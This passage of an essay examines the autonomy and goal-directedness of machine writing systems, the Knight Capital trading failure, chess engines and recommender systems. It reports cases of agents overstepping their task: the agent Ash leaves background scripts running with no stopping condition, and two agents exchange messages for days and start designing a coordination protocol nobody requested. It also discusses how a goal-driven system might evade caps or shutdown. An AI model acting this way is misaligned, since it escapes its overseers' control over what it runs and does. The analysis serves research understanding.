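People were heavily involved in developing the book. Gjertsen (2019) reports in *Springer Nature published its first machine-generated book* that development took 18 months. The team chose the number of chapters and sections and the length of the summaries. Several times they showed chemists at Springer Nature different versions of the interim results, asked which they preferred, and changed the settings accordingly. The chemists cared more about technical accuracy than style, and the book reflects this. People also wrote the preface. But nobody copy-edited the machine's text, because the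 publisher wanted readers to see its faults, as project leader Henning Schoenenberger told The Scholarly Kitchen in *The Robots Are Writing* (2019).

How autonomous Beta Writer was therefore depends on whether one includes the setup. People intervened constantly over the whole project, but once they had fixed the settings, the program arranged the chapters and composed the sentences on its own.

### WikiCrow

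FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built WikiCrow, a program that needs far less attention for each piece of writing. In *WikiCrow*, Rodriques (2023) counted 19,255 human protein-coding genes, of which only 3,639 had a proper Wikipedia article. The program generated drafts for the other 15,616, drawing on 871,000 papers. Each draft took about eight minutes, and 50 copies ran at once, so the batch needed roughly 42 hours of running time (Rodriques gives the total as a few days). Rodriques estimates that an expert would have needed 60,000 hours, about thirty years of full-time work.

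*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of WikiCrow that builds every article from the same set of questions about a gene's structure, function, interactions and role in disease. PaperQA, a language model agent that searches the scientific literature, answers each question, and an ordinary script joins the answers together. If one person starts the whole batch of 15,616 articles, there are about 0.00006 interventions per article. WikiCrow doesn't start itself, because somebody has to supply the list of genes.

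The FutureHouse team checked 100 statements from the first version against the cited papers and found that about 9% were incorrect. Skarlinski and colleagues tested the later version more strictly. They generated articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles, then gave experts a mixture of statements from both sets without revealing their sources.

| Statement | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
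|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The 13.5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 9%, because it includes true statements with the wrong reference attached. Of WikiCrow's 171 statements, 12 contradicted or exaggerated the sources or had no basis in them, compared with 26 of the 169 by Wikipedia's human contributors. A WikiCrow article cost $4.48 on average. The test covered only genes that people had already written up properly, so it doesn't show how often WikiCrow makes mistakes on the obscure genes in the original batch, where there may be less to find.

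### How much human work remained in 2026

By late 2026 programs of this kind could produce a survey of a whole research field. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their system, *SurveyWeave*, with seven others on 36 topics, mostly in computer science. SurveyWeave scored 87.5 out of 100, and the next best system scored 81.3. The judges were language models, and one of them was the same model that runs SurveyWeave, but SurveyWeave also came first on a separate test with a different judge. The comparison leaves out closed commercial systems designed for surveys.

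SurveyWeave uses three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. One collects papers, one writes the outline and one writes the text. They review each other's results, so a problem that appears during writing can lead to a new outline or a further search for papers. A survey is 15,000 to 22,000 words long, takes about 113 minutes to produce and costs about $28.

A person supplies a topic and a short description, and the system then works for nearly two hours. Nobody has to choose the number of chapters or rate interim drafts, as the chemists did for Beta Writer. But Zhang and colleagues had collected 294,000 papers in advance and set the system's parameters by hand. They list the need for a person to supply the topic as a limitation, and suggest that a later version could search the literature for subjects that deserve a survey.

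The surveys these programs write still have to be checked. SurveyWeave scored 97.7 for whether the survey cites its claims and whether the cited papers support them, so 20,000 words could still contain a fair number of uncited or unsupported claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that no widely adopted survey generator certifies that its references are real and correctly attributed. It describes the most serious failure as a confident synthesis that combines several papers into a claim that none of them makes. In 2019, Schoenenberger warned that review and quality checks might use up the time that faster writing saves.

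Other developers deliberately keep people involved throughout. Tian, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAuthorAI*, present a system designed to address language models' trouble with book-length work. Experts design the outline and revise the text sentence by sentence. Springer Nature published a book made with the system, *AI for Rock Dynamics*, and in a human evaluation of 100 articles, 82% were satisfactory. CoAuthorAI and SurveyWeave, both from 2026, do much the same job but sit near opposite ends of the autonomy scale because their developers want to ensure accuracy in different ways. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them, which is roughly the work that SurveyWeave leaves to people.

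### One pipeline with and without a person

CoAuthorAI and SurveyWeave differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of human involvement. Data-to-paper, a platform from the Technion in Israel, allows a better comparison. It starts from a dataset instead of papers and goes through 17 steps, including forming a hypothesis, writing and running the analysis code, searching the literature and writing each section of a research paper. In autopilot mode it does all this alone in about an hour, while in copilot mode a person can comment on the results of each step, which the model then revises.

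Ifargan, Hafner, Kishony and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research*, checked the resulting papers by hand.

| Task | Mode | Papers with sound analysis and conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey and social network data, system chooses the question | Autopilot | 8 of 10 |
| Records of COVID infections in health workers | Autopilot | 0 of 4 |
| The same records | Copilot | 1 of 1 |
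| Effects of a hospital policy, question given | Autopilot | 8 of 10 |
| Comparing a few prediction models, question given | Autopilot | 80–90% of 20 |
| Comparing many prediction models, question given | Autopilot | 1 of 10 |
| The same comparison | Copilot | 3 of 3 |

On simple tasks, the system succeeded alone in 80 to 90% of cases. On hard tasks, it nearly always failed alone and always succeeded with help, though the result with help is based on four papers. The help was modest, at about 15 short comments for the infection data, or 0.9 per step. The language models were versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. Newer models will probably show the same pattern but need a person only on harder tasks.

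Switching from copilot to autopilot immediately raises autonomy. It also lowers accuracy, but leaves the prompts, the automatic checks and the stopping point unchanged. This matches the maze, where a corrector raised the success rate but not the mouse's own score. Ifargan and colleagues measured errors, not goal-directedness, so their experiment can't rule out that the model works differently when a person comments. However, nothing in the design gives the model a new aim when the comments stop.

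The system's ability to choose its own research question is also less significant than it sounds, because choosing is just another step that produces text for the next prompt. The questions it chose were usually similar to or simpler than those in the published studies, and it cannot pursue follow-up questions that its results suggest.

### What happens when something blocks the outcome

One way to test whether a system steers towards an outcome is to block its usual route and see whether it tries another. The test is fair only if another route is open, because otherwise even a system with a strong goal will do nothing. A program that writes articles might be steering towards producing its own text, completing an accurate article, or having some effect on readers or the wider world. The published designs of these programs are detailed enough to predict most of the results of testing for each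 outcome.

The text such a program writes is the weakest candidate for its goal. Any program looks goal-directed towards exactly the output it produces, just as the mouse that always turns left looks goal-directed towards wherever it ends up. A program that had its output as a goal would also act to preserve that output when something interfered. If the operators had set Beta Writer to six chapters instead of four, it would have produced six and made no attempt to restore the four. Data-to-paper has no particular text to preserve, because its language models respond partly at random and every run on the same dataset gave a different paper.

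The programs differ in whether they are directed toward producing a finished and accurate article. Beta Writer groups and summarises whatever papers it has, even if half of them are removed, and does not try to fill the gaps. Something like this happened, because the program had access only to Springer Nature's publications, and the book leaves out everything that appeared in journals such as *Science*. Chiarcos acknowledged a related problem to Schwenkenbecher. If generous funding has produced a flood of papers on one subtopic, the program reproduces and amplifies that imbalance, and only an expert who reviews the literature by hand can correct it.

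PaperQA does respond to obstacles. If a search finds few relevant papers, it can search again with different keywords, including synonyms it finds in papers, and it can follow references from one useful paper to others. Skarlinski and colleagues found that a version that searched, gathered evidence and answered in a fixed order was significantly less accurate. PaperQA's search process is goal-directed on a small scale. An observer who knows that it is looking for evidence on a gene can predict that it will try a synonym when the first name fails, but could not predict this from a list of its past searches alone. Its responses are more varied than those of Bennett's thermostat, which can only close a switch.

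PaperQA's loop is not very persistent, though. In the most accurate runs, it averaged 1.26 searches per question, so most questions took only one, and it followed references about once every two questions. When it cannot find an answer, it can report that there is insufficient information and stop, as it did for 22% of the 248 questions in one test. A person who badly wanted the answer might write to the researchers or ask a library for the missing paper. PaperQA has no tools for either, so its failure to do these things is little evidence of how it would behave if it had them.

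If a section of a SurveyWeave survey lacks evidence, the agents can look for more papers. If they still lack evidence, they cut the section, merge it with another, narrow its subject or keep it short. The system chooses among these ways to complete the survey according to what went wrong. When finishing the survey conflicts with covering the subject fully, it gives up some coverage and finishes. It reviews the final text for at most three rounds, then stops even if major problems remain. It stops collecting papers when two batches of 100 in a row contain fewer than 4% relevant ones.

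Some of SurveyWeave's limits are instructions to the agents rather than restrictions in the code, so where it stops depends partly on whether the language model follows them. Beta Writer could not depart from its limits in this way. The parts of these systems have thus become more goal-directed since 2019, which has improved the results. When Zhang and colleagues removed the agents' ability to send work back to an earlier stage, the overall score fell from 88.5 to 84.0 on the topics they tested. Most of the quality remained, which suggests that the system could still do useful unattended work if its agents were less goal-directed.

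Data-to-paper provides a case of a blocked outcome. The infection records came in two files with uneven time intervals, and in autopilot mode the system merged the files wrongly or added up the intervals wrongly in all four attempts. These errors ruled out an accurate paper, but the system completed a paper every time. The platform checks for crashes and many common statistical mistakes, so if the code had crashed, the system would have read the error message and rewritten it, but these errors triggered no check. In practice, then, the system steers towards a paper that passes its checks, and such a paper can still be inaccurate in ways the checks don't cover. This narrower goal predicts the same behaviour as a goal of accuracy in the easy cases and predicts the hard ones better, although the result also fits a system that aimed for accuracy and failed to notice the problem.

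All these programs check the accuracy of their text only by comparing it with the sources. If the sources are wrong, a faithful article will be wrong too, and nothing in the process will detect the error.

### Readers who never come

An effect on readers is the candidate that matters most for safety, because it lies outside the document. In an LSE blog post on Beta Writer, the sociologist Harry Collins describes a paper that was published but had no effect on the science. In the 1996 paper, the physicist Joseph Weber argued that his old, discredited detections of gravitational waves had been right. He reported that they coincided with bursts of gamma rays, a finding important enough for a Nobel Prize if true. Collins spent weeks asking physicists in the field about the paper and could not find one who had read it.

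A scientist whose paper goes unread can give talks, write to colleagues or try another journal. Beta Writer would have done nothing if nobody had opened *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, because no information about readers reached it. People downloaded the free book 357,000 times in about a year and cited it 14 times, which did not affect the program either. WikiCrow also gets no information about its readers. If they came to prefer much shorter articles, a program with the goal of being read would shorten its articles, but WikiCrow's would stay the same length. Attributing that goal to WikiCrow therefore adds nothing to a description of its procedure.

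The people behind Beta Writer did have goals of this kind. Springer Nature wanted to help researchers cope with the volume of new papers and to start a public debate about machine-generated writing, according to its announcement, *Springer Nature publishes its first machine-generated book* (2019). Schoenenberger told The Scholarly Kitchen that the company was studying users' reactions to find better settings. The publisher and the program, taken as one system, do steer towards an effect on readers and would respond to an obstacle by changing the next book, but the people do all of the steering. Physics Today guessed that Beta Writer could not have explained why it wrote the book, and people wrote the preface that explains it.

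The blocking test therefore distinguishes a goal within a task from a goal in the world. PaperQA has a goal within a task. It looks for enough evidence to answer a question, using the means the task provides, and stops when the attempt ends. A system with a goal in the world would still have something to pursue after the document was complete, and might pursue it by means other than the document. Over days of unattended work, WikiCrow pursues tens of thousands of brief goals within tasks. These don't combine into a goal in the world, because each article is separate and a mistake about one gene doesn't affect the article on the next.

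### Giving the whole system a goal

The simplest way to change this would be to let the effects of published articles influence the program. Beta Writer's developers did something similar by hand, on a small scale, when they adjusted the settings before publication to suit the chemists' preferences. Suppose they had instead used an algorithm that, after each book, shifted the settings towards those that had attracted more downloads. Over many books, the program would come to favour certain subjects, titles and kinds of claim, and it would favour accuracy only as far as accuracy increased downloads.

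Citations could serve the same purpose, but slowly. Fourteen in a year is very little to learn from compared with 357,000 downloads.

Training of this kind would not guarantee a goal in the world. A program might learn only a habit in Dung's sense, such as writing catchy titles, and keep writing them after readers had tired of them. Hiding the articles from search engines could help distinguish such a habit from a goal. A program with only the habit would carry on as before. One that steered towards readers might rename the articles, post them on another site or write about something else, provided it could see its readership while it worked and had the tools to respond. That program would be goal-directed as a whole, but it would need the same amount of supervision as before.

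A program could also become more goal-directed in a less obvious way. Zhang and colleagues propose that SurveyWeave keep a survey up to date by revising the affected sections whenever new papers appear. Such a system would have no goals concerning readers, but it would run indefinitely and correct the survey after each new paper, much as a thermostat corrects a drop in temperature. It would be maintaining a state of the world, namely a published survey that agrees with the current literature. That goal is narrow and probably harmless, but this one change would increase both the program's autonomy and its goal-directedness.

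## A trading program that ran without a target: Knight Capital, 2012

The writing programs all stop when they finish a document. On 1 August 2012, a share-trading program at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, ran without the code that should have stopped it and lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program had once worked towards a definite result but no longer did, so the case shows what can happen to a system's autonomy when its goal-directedness disappears.

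The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How the failure happened

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill them. Its code included an old routine called Power Peg. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares that the child orders had traded, and the routine stopped sending child orders once the total reached the size of the parent order.

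Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, but nobody noticed because the old routine wasn't retested.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the installation. The flag still activated Power Peg on that server.

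When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

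From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read such messages. After the market opened, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the flag to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight initially estimated its loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, Popper (2012) reported in *The New York Times*. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the "technology issue", so most of the losses stood. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

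### What the router lost with its counter

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. With the counter connected, it sends five orders and stops. If one of those orders buys only 40 shares, the router sends another for the remaining 60. We can predict all of this, including the stop, by assuming that the router's goal is to fill the customer's order, so the working router is goal-directed in a small way.

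Without the counter, the router sends the same first five orders, so an observer could not tell the two versions apart until the sixth. From then on, the customer's holding has no effect on what the router does. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, published in 2012 before the SEC released its findings, the technologist George Michaels guessed the fault correctly and compared the program to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps pouring out water because it has no stop function.

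Saying that the router had acquired a new goal, to trade as many shares as possible, adds nothing to the statement that the routine kept repeating an order, as with the mouse that always turns left. That goal fits every order the router sent, but a system trying to maximise its trading would have had no reason, if it had a choice, to trade about 100 shares at a time or to keep to the stocks in its customers' orders. The routine may still have responded to prices or to the supply of shares, but it no longer responded to whether its purpose had been met.

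*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account based partly on insiders, describes Power Peg's original use differently from the SEC. A trader would open an order at a fixed price, the router would renew it each time it filled, and the trader would cancel it when the market was about to move. The counter was only a backstop, set at a very large number. If this is right, the trader had always done much of the steering, and the router on its own was less goal-directed to begin with than the SEC's description suggests.

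On either account, the router still needed no approval for any of its trades. By one measure, human acts per step, it became more autonomous. In the example, one customer order leads to five child orders, or 0.2 human acts per step. On 1 August, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 0.00005 human acts per trade. The fault lowered the rate by multiplying the number of steps, which is a good reason not to treat a low rate as a sign of competence.

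The router was therefore still autonomous after it lost its target, in the sense that it ran without human direction, but from the first unwanted trade it was no longer autonomous in the sense of doing a job properly without human correction. The case shows that a machine can act for a long time, and with great effect, without steering towards anything, but not that it can do useful work that way.

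### The same fault in language model agents

Language model agents also have faults of this kind. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, calls it a "termination miss" when an agent keeps reasoning or using tools after producing its final answer. This closely resembles the router's sixth order.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run indefinitely. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those searched. All 68 lacked an effective limit, such as a maximum number of attempts. The study analysed the code without running it, so it does not show whether any of these loops ran indefinitely in practice.

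Many of these loops, unlike Knight's, stop once they have achieved their purpose. An assistant published by NVIDIA prompts its language model for a reply and, if the reply is empty, adds a request for "a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of tries. It stops as soon as the model gives a usable answer, so it runs away only if the model never gives one. A fixed limit on the number of steps would stop both this loop and Knight's router, but only the router, which kept running after it had succeeded, had stopped being goal-directed.

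*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match to Knight's failure. The researchers asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When a researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two scripts running.

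In another test, the researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents began to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for. The scripts and the router repeated the same thing indefinitely, while the two agents started a new project. A system that includes a language model may therefore develop goals when it has no stopping point.

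### Compared with a wrong goal

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) defines an autonomous system as one that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. The definition doesn't mention goals, and it covers toasters and thermostats. His concept of damage potential can be used to compare the harm from these failures. It is the harm a system could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it, and it depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works and how long the correction takes.

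Stopping the trading took far too long. The exchange phoned Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that other trading firms typically had a single command that halted everything, and that their staff were astonished by the delay. Accounts differ on whether Knight or the exchange finally cut off the trading. If the losses grew at a steady rate, stopping at 9:35 would have limited them to roughly $50 million.

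An automatic limit would have worked faster. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the router. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Linking the two would have been enough because the router had no process for finding a way around the limit.

The router didn't adapt to other obstacles either. The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) describes how other firms' programs detected the faulty orders and began to trade against Knight. A trader in Knight's position would have changed tactics or stopped, but the router carried on. Engineers trying to remove the fault spread it to seven more servers by reinstating the old code. From the outside, the spread might have looked like resistance.

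A wrong target can do less harm than a missing one, because the target also limits how much the router trades. If the counter had worked but someone had set the target to ten times each customer's order, the router would have reached the wrong target and then stopped. For 212 orders of 500 shares, it would have traded about a million shares instead of 397 million.

An open-ended wrong goal has no such limit. If a capable system aimed to trade as much as possible, it might respond to a cap on one account by opening another or splitting its orders to stay under the cap. In Scharre's terms, the time until correction would then depend partly on the system, whereas at Knight it depended entirely on people. The system would still need the means to get around the cap and the ability to work out that using them would help. A chess program with the wrong goal is no harder to switch off, because it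 has no way to recognize or prevent a shutdown.

Dung also argues that a system without at least minimal goal-directedness will not systematically accumulate power. Knight's router accumulated billions of dollars' worth of shares, but it did not use them for anything, and it would have traded the same way if they had been worthless. Goals therefore matter most for harm that continues after people have noticed it and started to intervene. Knight's router did its harm within an hour, and speed and access to the market were enough for that.

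### Whether real independence requires goals

Dung nevertheless holds that a system has no autonomy at all unless it is at least minimally goal-directed, though a system can be goal-directed without being autonomous. He discusses a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random. He grants that, strictly speaking, it could act without outside intervention, but its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, and he argues that "real independence" from outside control requires goals of one's own.

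Dung's claim is about what to call autonomy, so no observation could count against it. Someone who disagrees can accept every fact about the robot, including that nobody steers it and that no goal predicts its movements. Dung doesn't claim that machines without goals soon get stuck unless people step in, which one could test by leaving some alone.

Dung's rule therefore seems to be a decision about how to use words. It could also be a claim about what agency really is, since he presents his account as neutral between describing agency and offering a useful concept of it. But even if the rule were true of agency itself, it would not predict how often people have to intervene in the running of a machine that has no goals.

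There is still a good case for Dung's usage. A landslide needs no human direction, approval or correction, but it would be absurd to put it at the top of a scale of autonomy. Dung wants an account of agency to stay close to how scientists, philosophers and ordinary speakers use the word, and few of them would call a landslide an agent. He also wants the account to help identify AI systems that might act against people's interests over a long period. A robot that acts at random poses little danger of that kind, even if it is rarely supervised, so excluding it serves his purpose.

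A simpler way to exclude the landslide, though, is to apply the word "autonomous" only to machines that someone has set to a task. People can then use the task to judge when to correct the machine, and the task can belong to the owner rather than the machine. Knight's customers wanted a certain number of shares, so 397 million was obviously wrong, even though the eighth server was no longer trading towards any target.

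Dung's rule also gives awkward results in the Knight case. When trading opened, the same staff watched all eight servers the same way. If the faulty routine had no goals left, the rule implies that seven servers had some autonomy and the eighth had none, although the eighth was doing nearly all the damage without anyone's approval. A risk manager who used "autonomy" this way would need another word for what the eighth server was doing.

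Dung's view is best supported if "independence from outside control" means withstanding interference rather than merely not receiving any. If someone pushes the random robot into a corner, it has no tendency to return to where it was, whereas a robot looking for its charger will turn round and continue the search. Goals are not the only source of this independence, since a very heavy robot is also hard to push, but they allow a system to recover from many different disturbances, including some its designers never considered. Understood this way, the claim that autonomy depends on goals is a claim about machines that one can test by interfering with them. The router had almost no independence of this kind, because it stopped trading as soon as someone disconnected it from the market.

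## Chess engines and recommender systems: pursuing an outcome only when called

Knight's router kept trading after it had lost its target. A chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) has the opposite combination of properties. It pursues a win very consistently, but it does nothing until it receives a command. Video recommendation systems are similar, except that the outcome they pursue is a human behavior.

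### How a chess engine finds a move

The Stockfish project, whose chess engine regularly wins the computer championships, released version 19 in September 2026. The engine starts from the current position and searches through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. Games are too long to search to the end, so it stops at some depth and uses a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position is. The engine then works backwards from these estimates, assuming it will pick the best continuation on its own turns and the opponent will pick the one worst for Stockfish.

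If the opponent has two replies to move A, and the engine would have a 60% chance of winning after one and 45% after the other, the engine values A at 45% because it assumes the opponent will choose the stronger reply. If the first reply it examines after move B leaves it only a 30% chance, it can reject B without examining the other replies, since B can't be worth more than 30%. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the engine search much deeper in the same time. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) contrasts it with the method of AlphaZero, an engine that learned by playing millions of games against itself. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that look most promising, but it also chooses moves based on where they lead.

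Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Following its calculations is therefore even less practical than it was for Dennett's chess computers, and assuming that its goal is to win is still the better way to predict what it will do. Someone who knows the rules but nothing about the code can expect the engine to take an undefended queen and to carry out a checkmate once it has found one. Most people can't predict its exact moves in difficult positions, because they would have to play as well as it does, but they can predict the result.

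A chess engine's goal does not extend beyond the board. A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, objects to the idea that a program trained to win in a narrow domain will try to win in the real world. One reply is that nobody expects this of Stockfish, and the worry is that a system trained to act in the real world would be as relentless there as Stockfish is within a chess game. The two positions are compatible, but neither supports the post's title, because the engine clearly steers the game toward a win.

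### Why it does nothing between turns

Chess engines usually have no board or clock of their own and exchange text commands with a separate program that displays the game. ShredderChess' *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen* sets out the standard for these commands. Under this standard, an engine must never start calculating until it receives the command "go", even to "ponder", which means to think during the opponent's turn. While it waits, the engine can read input but doesn't search.

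The engine waits for a "go" command by convention, and this convention doesn't affect how it ranks positions. If a short script rather than a person sends the command, the engine's autonomy rises. But given the same position, settings and thinking time, it searches exactly as before, so its goal-directedness stays the same.

How low a chess engine's autonomy is against a human opponent depends on what counts as a step. If each move is a step, a human acts once per step. But if each position searched is a step, the engine takes 5 billion steps without human approval in a ten-second search at 500 million positions a second. Moves are the better unit for most purposes, because only moves affect anything outside the engine.

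### A recommender that learns from watch time

In Crook's example, developers train a video recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The reward here is the time users spend watching. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and session length as its main targets around 2011–2012.

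Crook refers to a recommender system that Chen, Beutel and colleagues built for YouTube and described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). When a user visits, a network condenses their history into a list of numbers that represents their current state. It uses these numbers to give each of millions of videos a probability, then draws its suggestions partly at random. The platform records what the user does next. Ignored suggestions get no reward, while clicks and viewing can produce one, and the system adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

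Training changes the network in the direction

Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of recommending video aₜ to a user in state sₜ, Rₜ is the total reward that followed, and ∇ is the direction of change in the network's settings that raises the logarithm fastest. Put simply, the more viewing followed a suggestion, the more strongly training pushes the network to make that suggestion again in similar circumstances. The updated network then serves users, and their responses become new training data in less than 24 hours.

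Most of the data comes from older recommenders, whose choices can distort what a new one learns. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender chooses the worst items most often. By their formula, a network that learns from this data without correction will choose the items worth 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6% each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time. The correction weights each record by the new network's probability of making that choice divided by the old recommender's. With it, the network learns to choose the best item every time. Training a system on a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward, because the result also depends on how the training handles its data.

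In a live test on YouTube, a further correction to account for showing several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. One would expect this from a system that learns from watch time rather than clicks.

### Crook's ratings and the two senses of autonomy

Crook rates the recommender high on goal-directedness because training on a measurable objective has shaped all its actions to serve that objective. He rates its autonomy low to moderate because his definition of autonomy requires a system to initiate actions, and he calls the recommender "fundamentally reactive". He marks down its temporal coherence too, since it is inactive between requests.

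The first rating fits some recommenders better than others. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically train a common type of recommender just to predict the next item a user will choose. Even some deployed systems that use reinforcement learning mainly learn to agree with another model's ranking rather than to optimise long-term reward. Such a system may increase viewing, but the goal of long-term viewing predicts its choices less well.

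Matveev and colleagues' own music recommender is closer to a chess engine. Its reward for each track is 1 for a "like" plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the listener plays. A reward counts for 10% less with each track further ahead, so a like ten tracks ahead counts for 35% of its full value. An optional procedure uses a model of the listener to simulate responses to different recommendations, then picks the recommendation with the best predicted long-term result. The listener takes the place of the opponent in the search, though the system doesn't assume that listeners will choose what is worst for it. More simulation led to higher predicted rewards, but Matveev and colleagues tested the system only on recorded data and simulated users.

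A recommender that runs only when prompted can still operate with hardly any supervision. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Opening the app or swiping to a new video sends a request. The system narrows billions of videos to several million, predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, and combines these predictions into a score using weights that reflect the company's business goals. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos. A typical user sees about 400 videos a day, which takes 20 to 40 such rounds, and nobody reviews each choice.

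The recommender system has little autonomy if autonomy means starting its own work, but a great deal if it means working without supervision. A user's swipe sets the system to work, but the user isn't checking what it does. Like an opponent's move in chess, the swipe comes from the person whose behaviour the system is steering.

### A campaign to make people stop watching

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, this platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the recommender added a bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

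Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been giving some people less celebrity content than they wanted. The reminders were meant to reduce viewing, but they drew a strong response. The recommender learned from that response and put more celebrity videos in later feeds, which increased viewing.

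Because the platform assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the campaign raised use, but the reason is less certain. Only 18.5% of users in the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, their effect on the people the bonus reached must have been about six times the average, which is large for one video that generally lasted less than thirty seconds. The experiment also measured behaviour, not preferences. According to Luo and colleagues, the system discovered tastes that people already had, and the results are consistent with those tastes staying the same.

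The recommender pushed viewing up simply by scoring videos and learning from responses as it always did. Much of the steering therefore happened over days and weeks, in the cycle of showing videos, recording responses and updating the model. No part of the system had to recognise the campaign as an obstacle, although from outside the recommender seems to have got round one that the platform put in its way.

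### Why users may not notice

Crook argues that people are poor at noticing this kind of goal-directedness. He cites psychological research suggesting that people recognise agents automatically, from some combination of a body, self-propelled movement, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. Fast learning and flexible behaviour also make an agent hard to deal with, but people can't easily see them. A runner who meets a growling dog notices the danger and can take another route. A recommender learns and adapts, but it has no body and stays still until someone swipes, so little about it makes users wary.

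This matters when the system is "adversarial". Crook calls a system adversarial to a person, whatever its designers intended, if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals. Watch time is such a measure for someone who means to sleep but keeps watching, though not for someone with a free evening.

For the recommender's combination of properties to help explain a harm, Crook requires four things:

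- The person suffers harm from acting against their own considered goals while using the system.
- The system is adversarial to that person.
- The harm would have been smaller if the system had been less goal-directed, flexible or able to learn.
- The harm would have been smaller if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

Crook applies these conditions to compulsive use of digital media and thinks the first three are plausibly met. The fourth is the most doubtful. He points to studies in which people responded differently to a system when researchers described it differently, but calls this evidence merely suggestive.

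Everyone who plays a chess engine knows that it is trying to win, even though it has no body and acts only when prompted. This counts against the idea that people overlook goals in systems that wait for a prompt. Players may recognise the engine's goal because they have been told who the opponent is. That would support Crook's suggestion that platforms could be required to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. It is unclear whether a notice would change much. When the sleep reminders directly advised people to stop, they watched more, although the reminders concerned the time of night and not what the feed was optimising.

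### When a program that grades moves becomes a player

If a recommender's pursuit of watch time lies partly in its training cycle, a goal may not always belong to the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an advanced AI system without goals, assumes a fairly sharp line between models that have goals and models that don't. It defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess-playing AI meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not if its training rewards only accurate probabilities.

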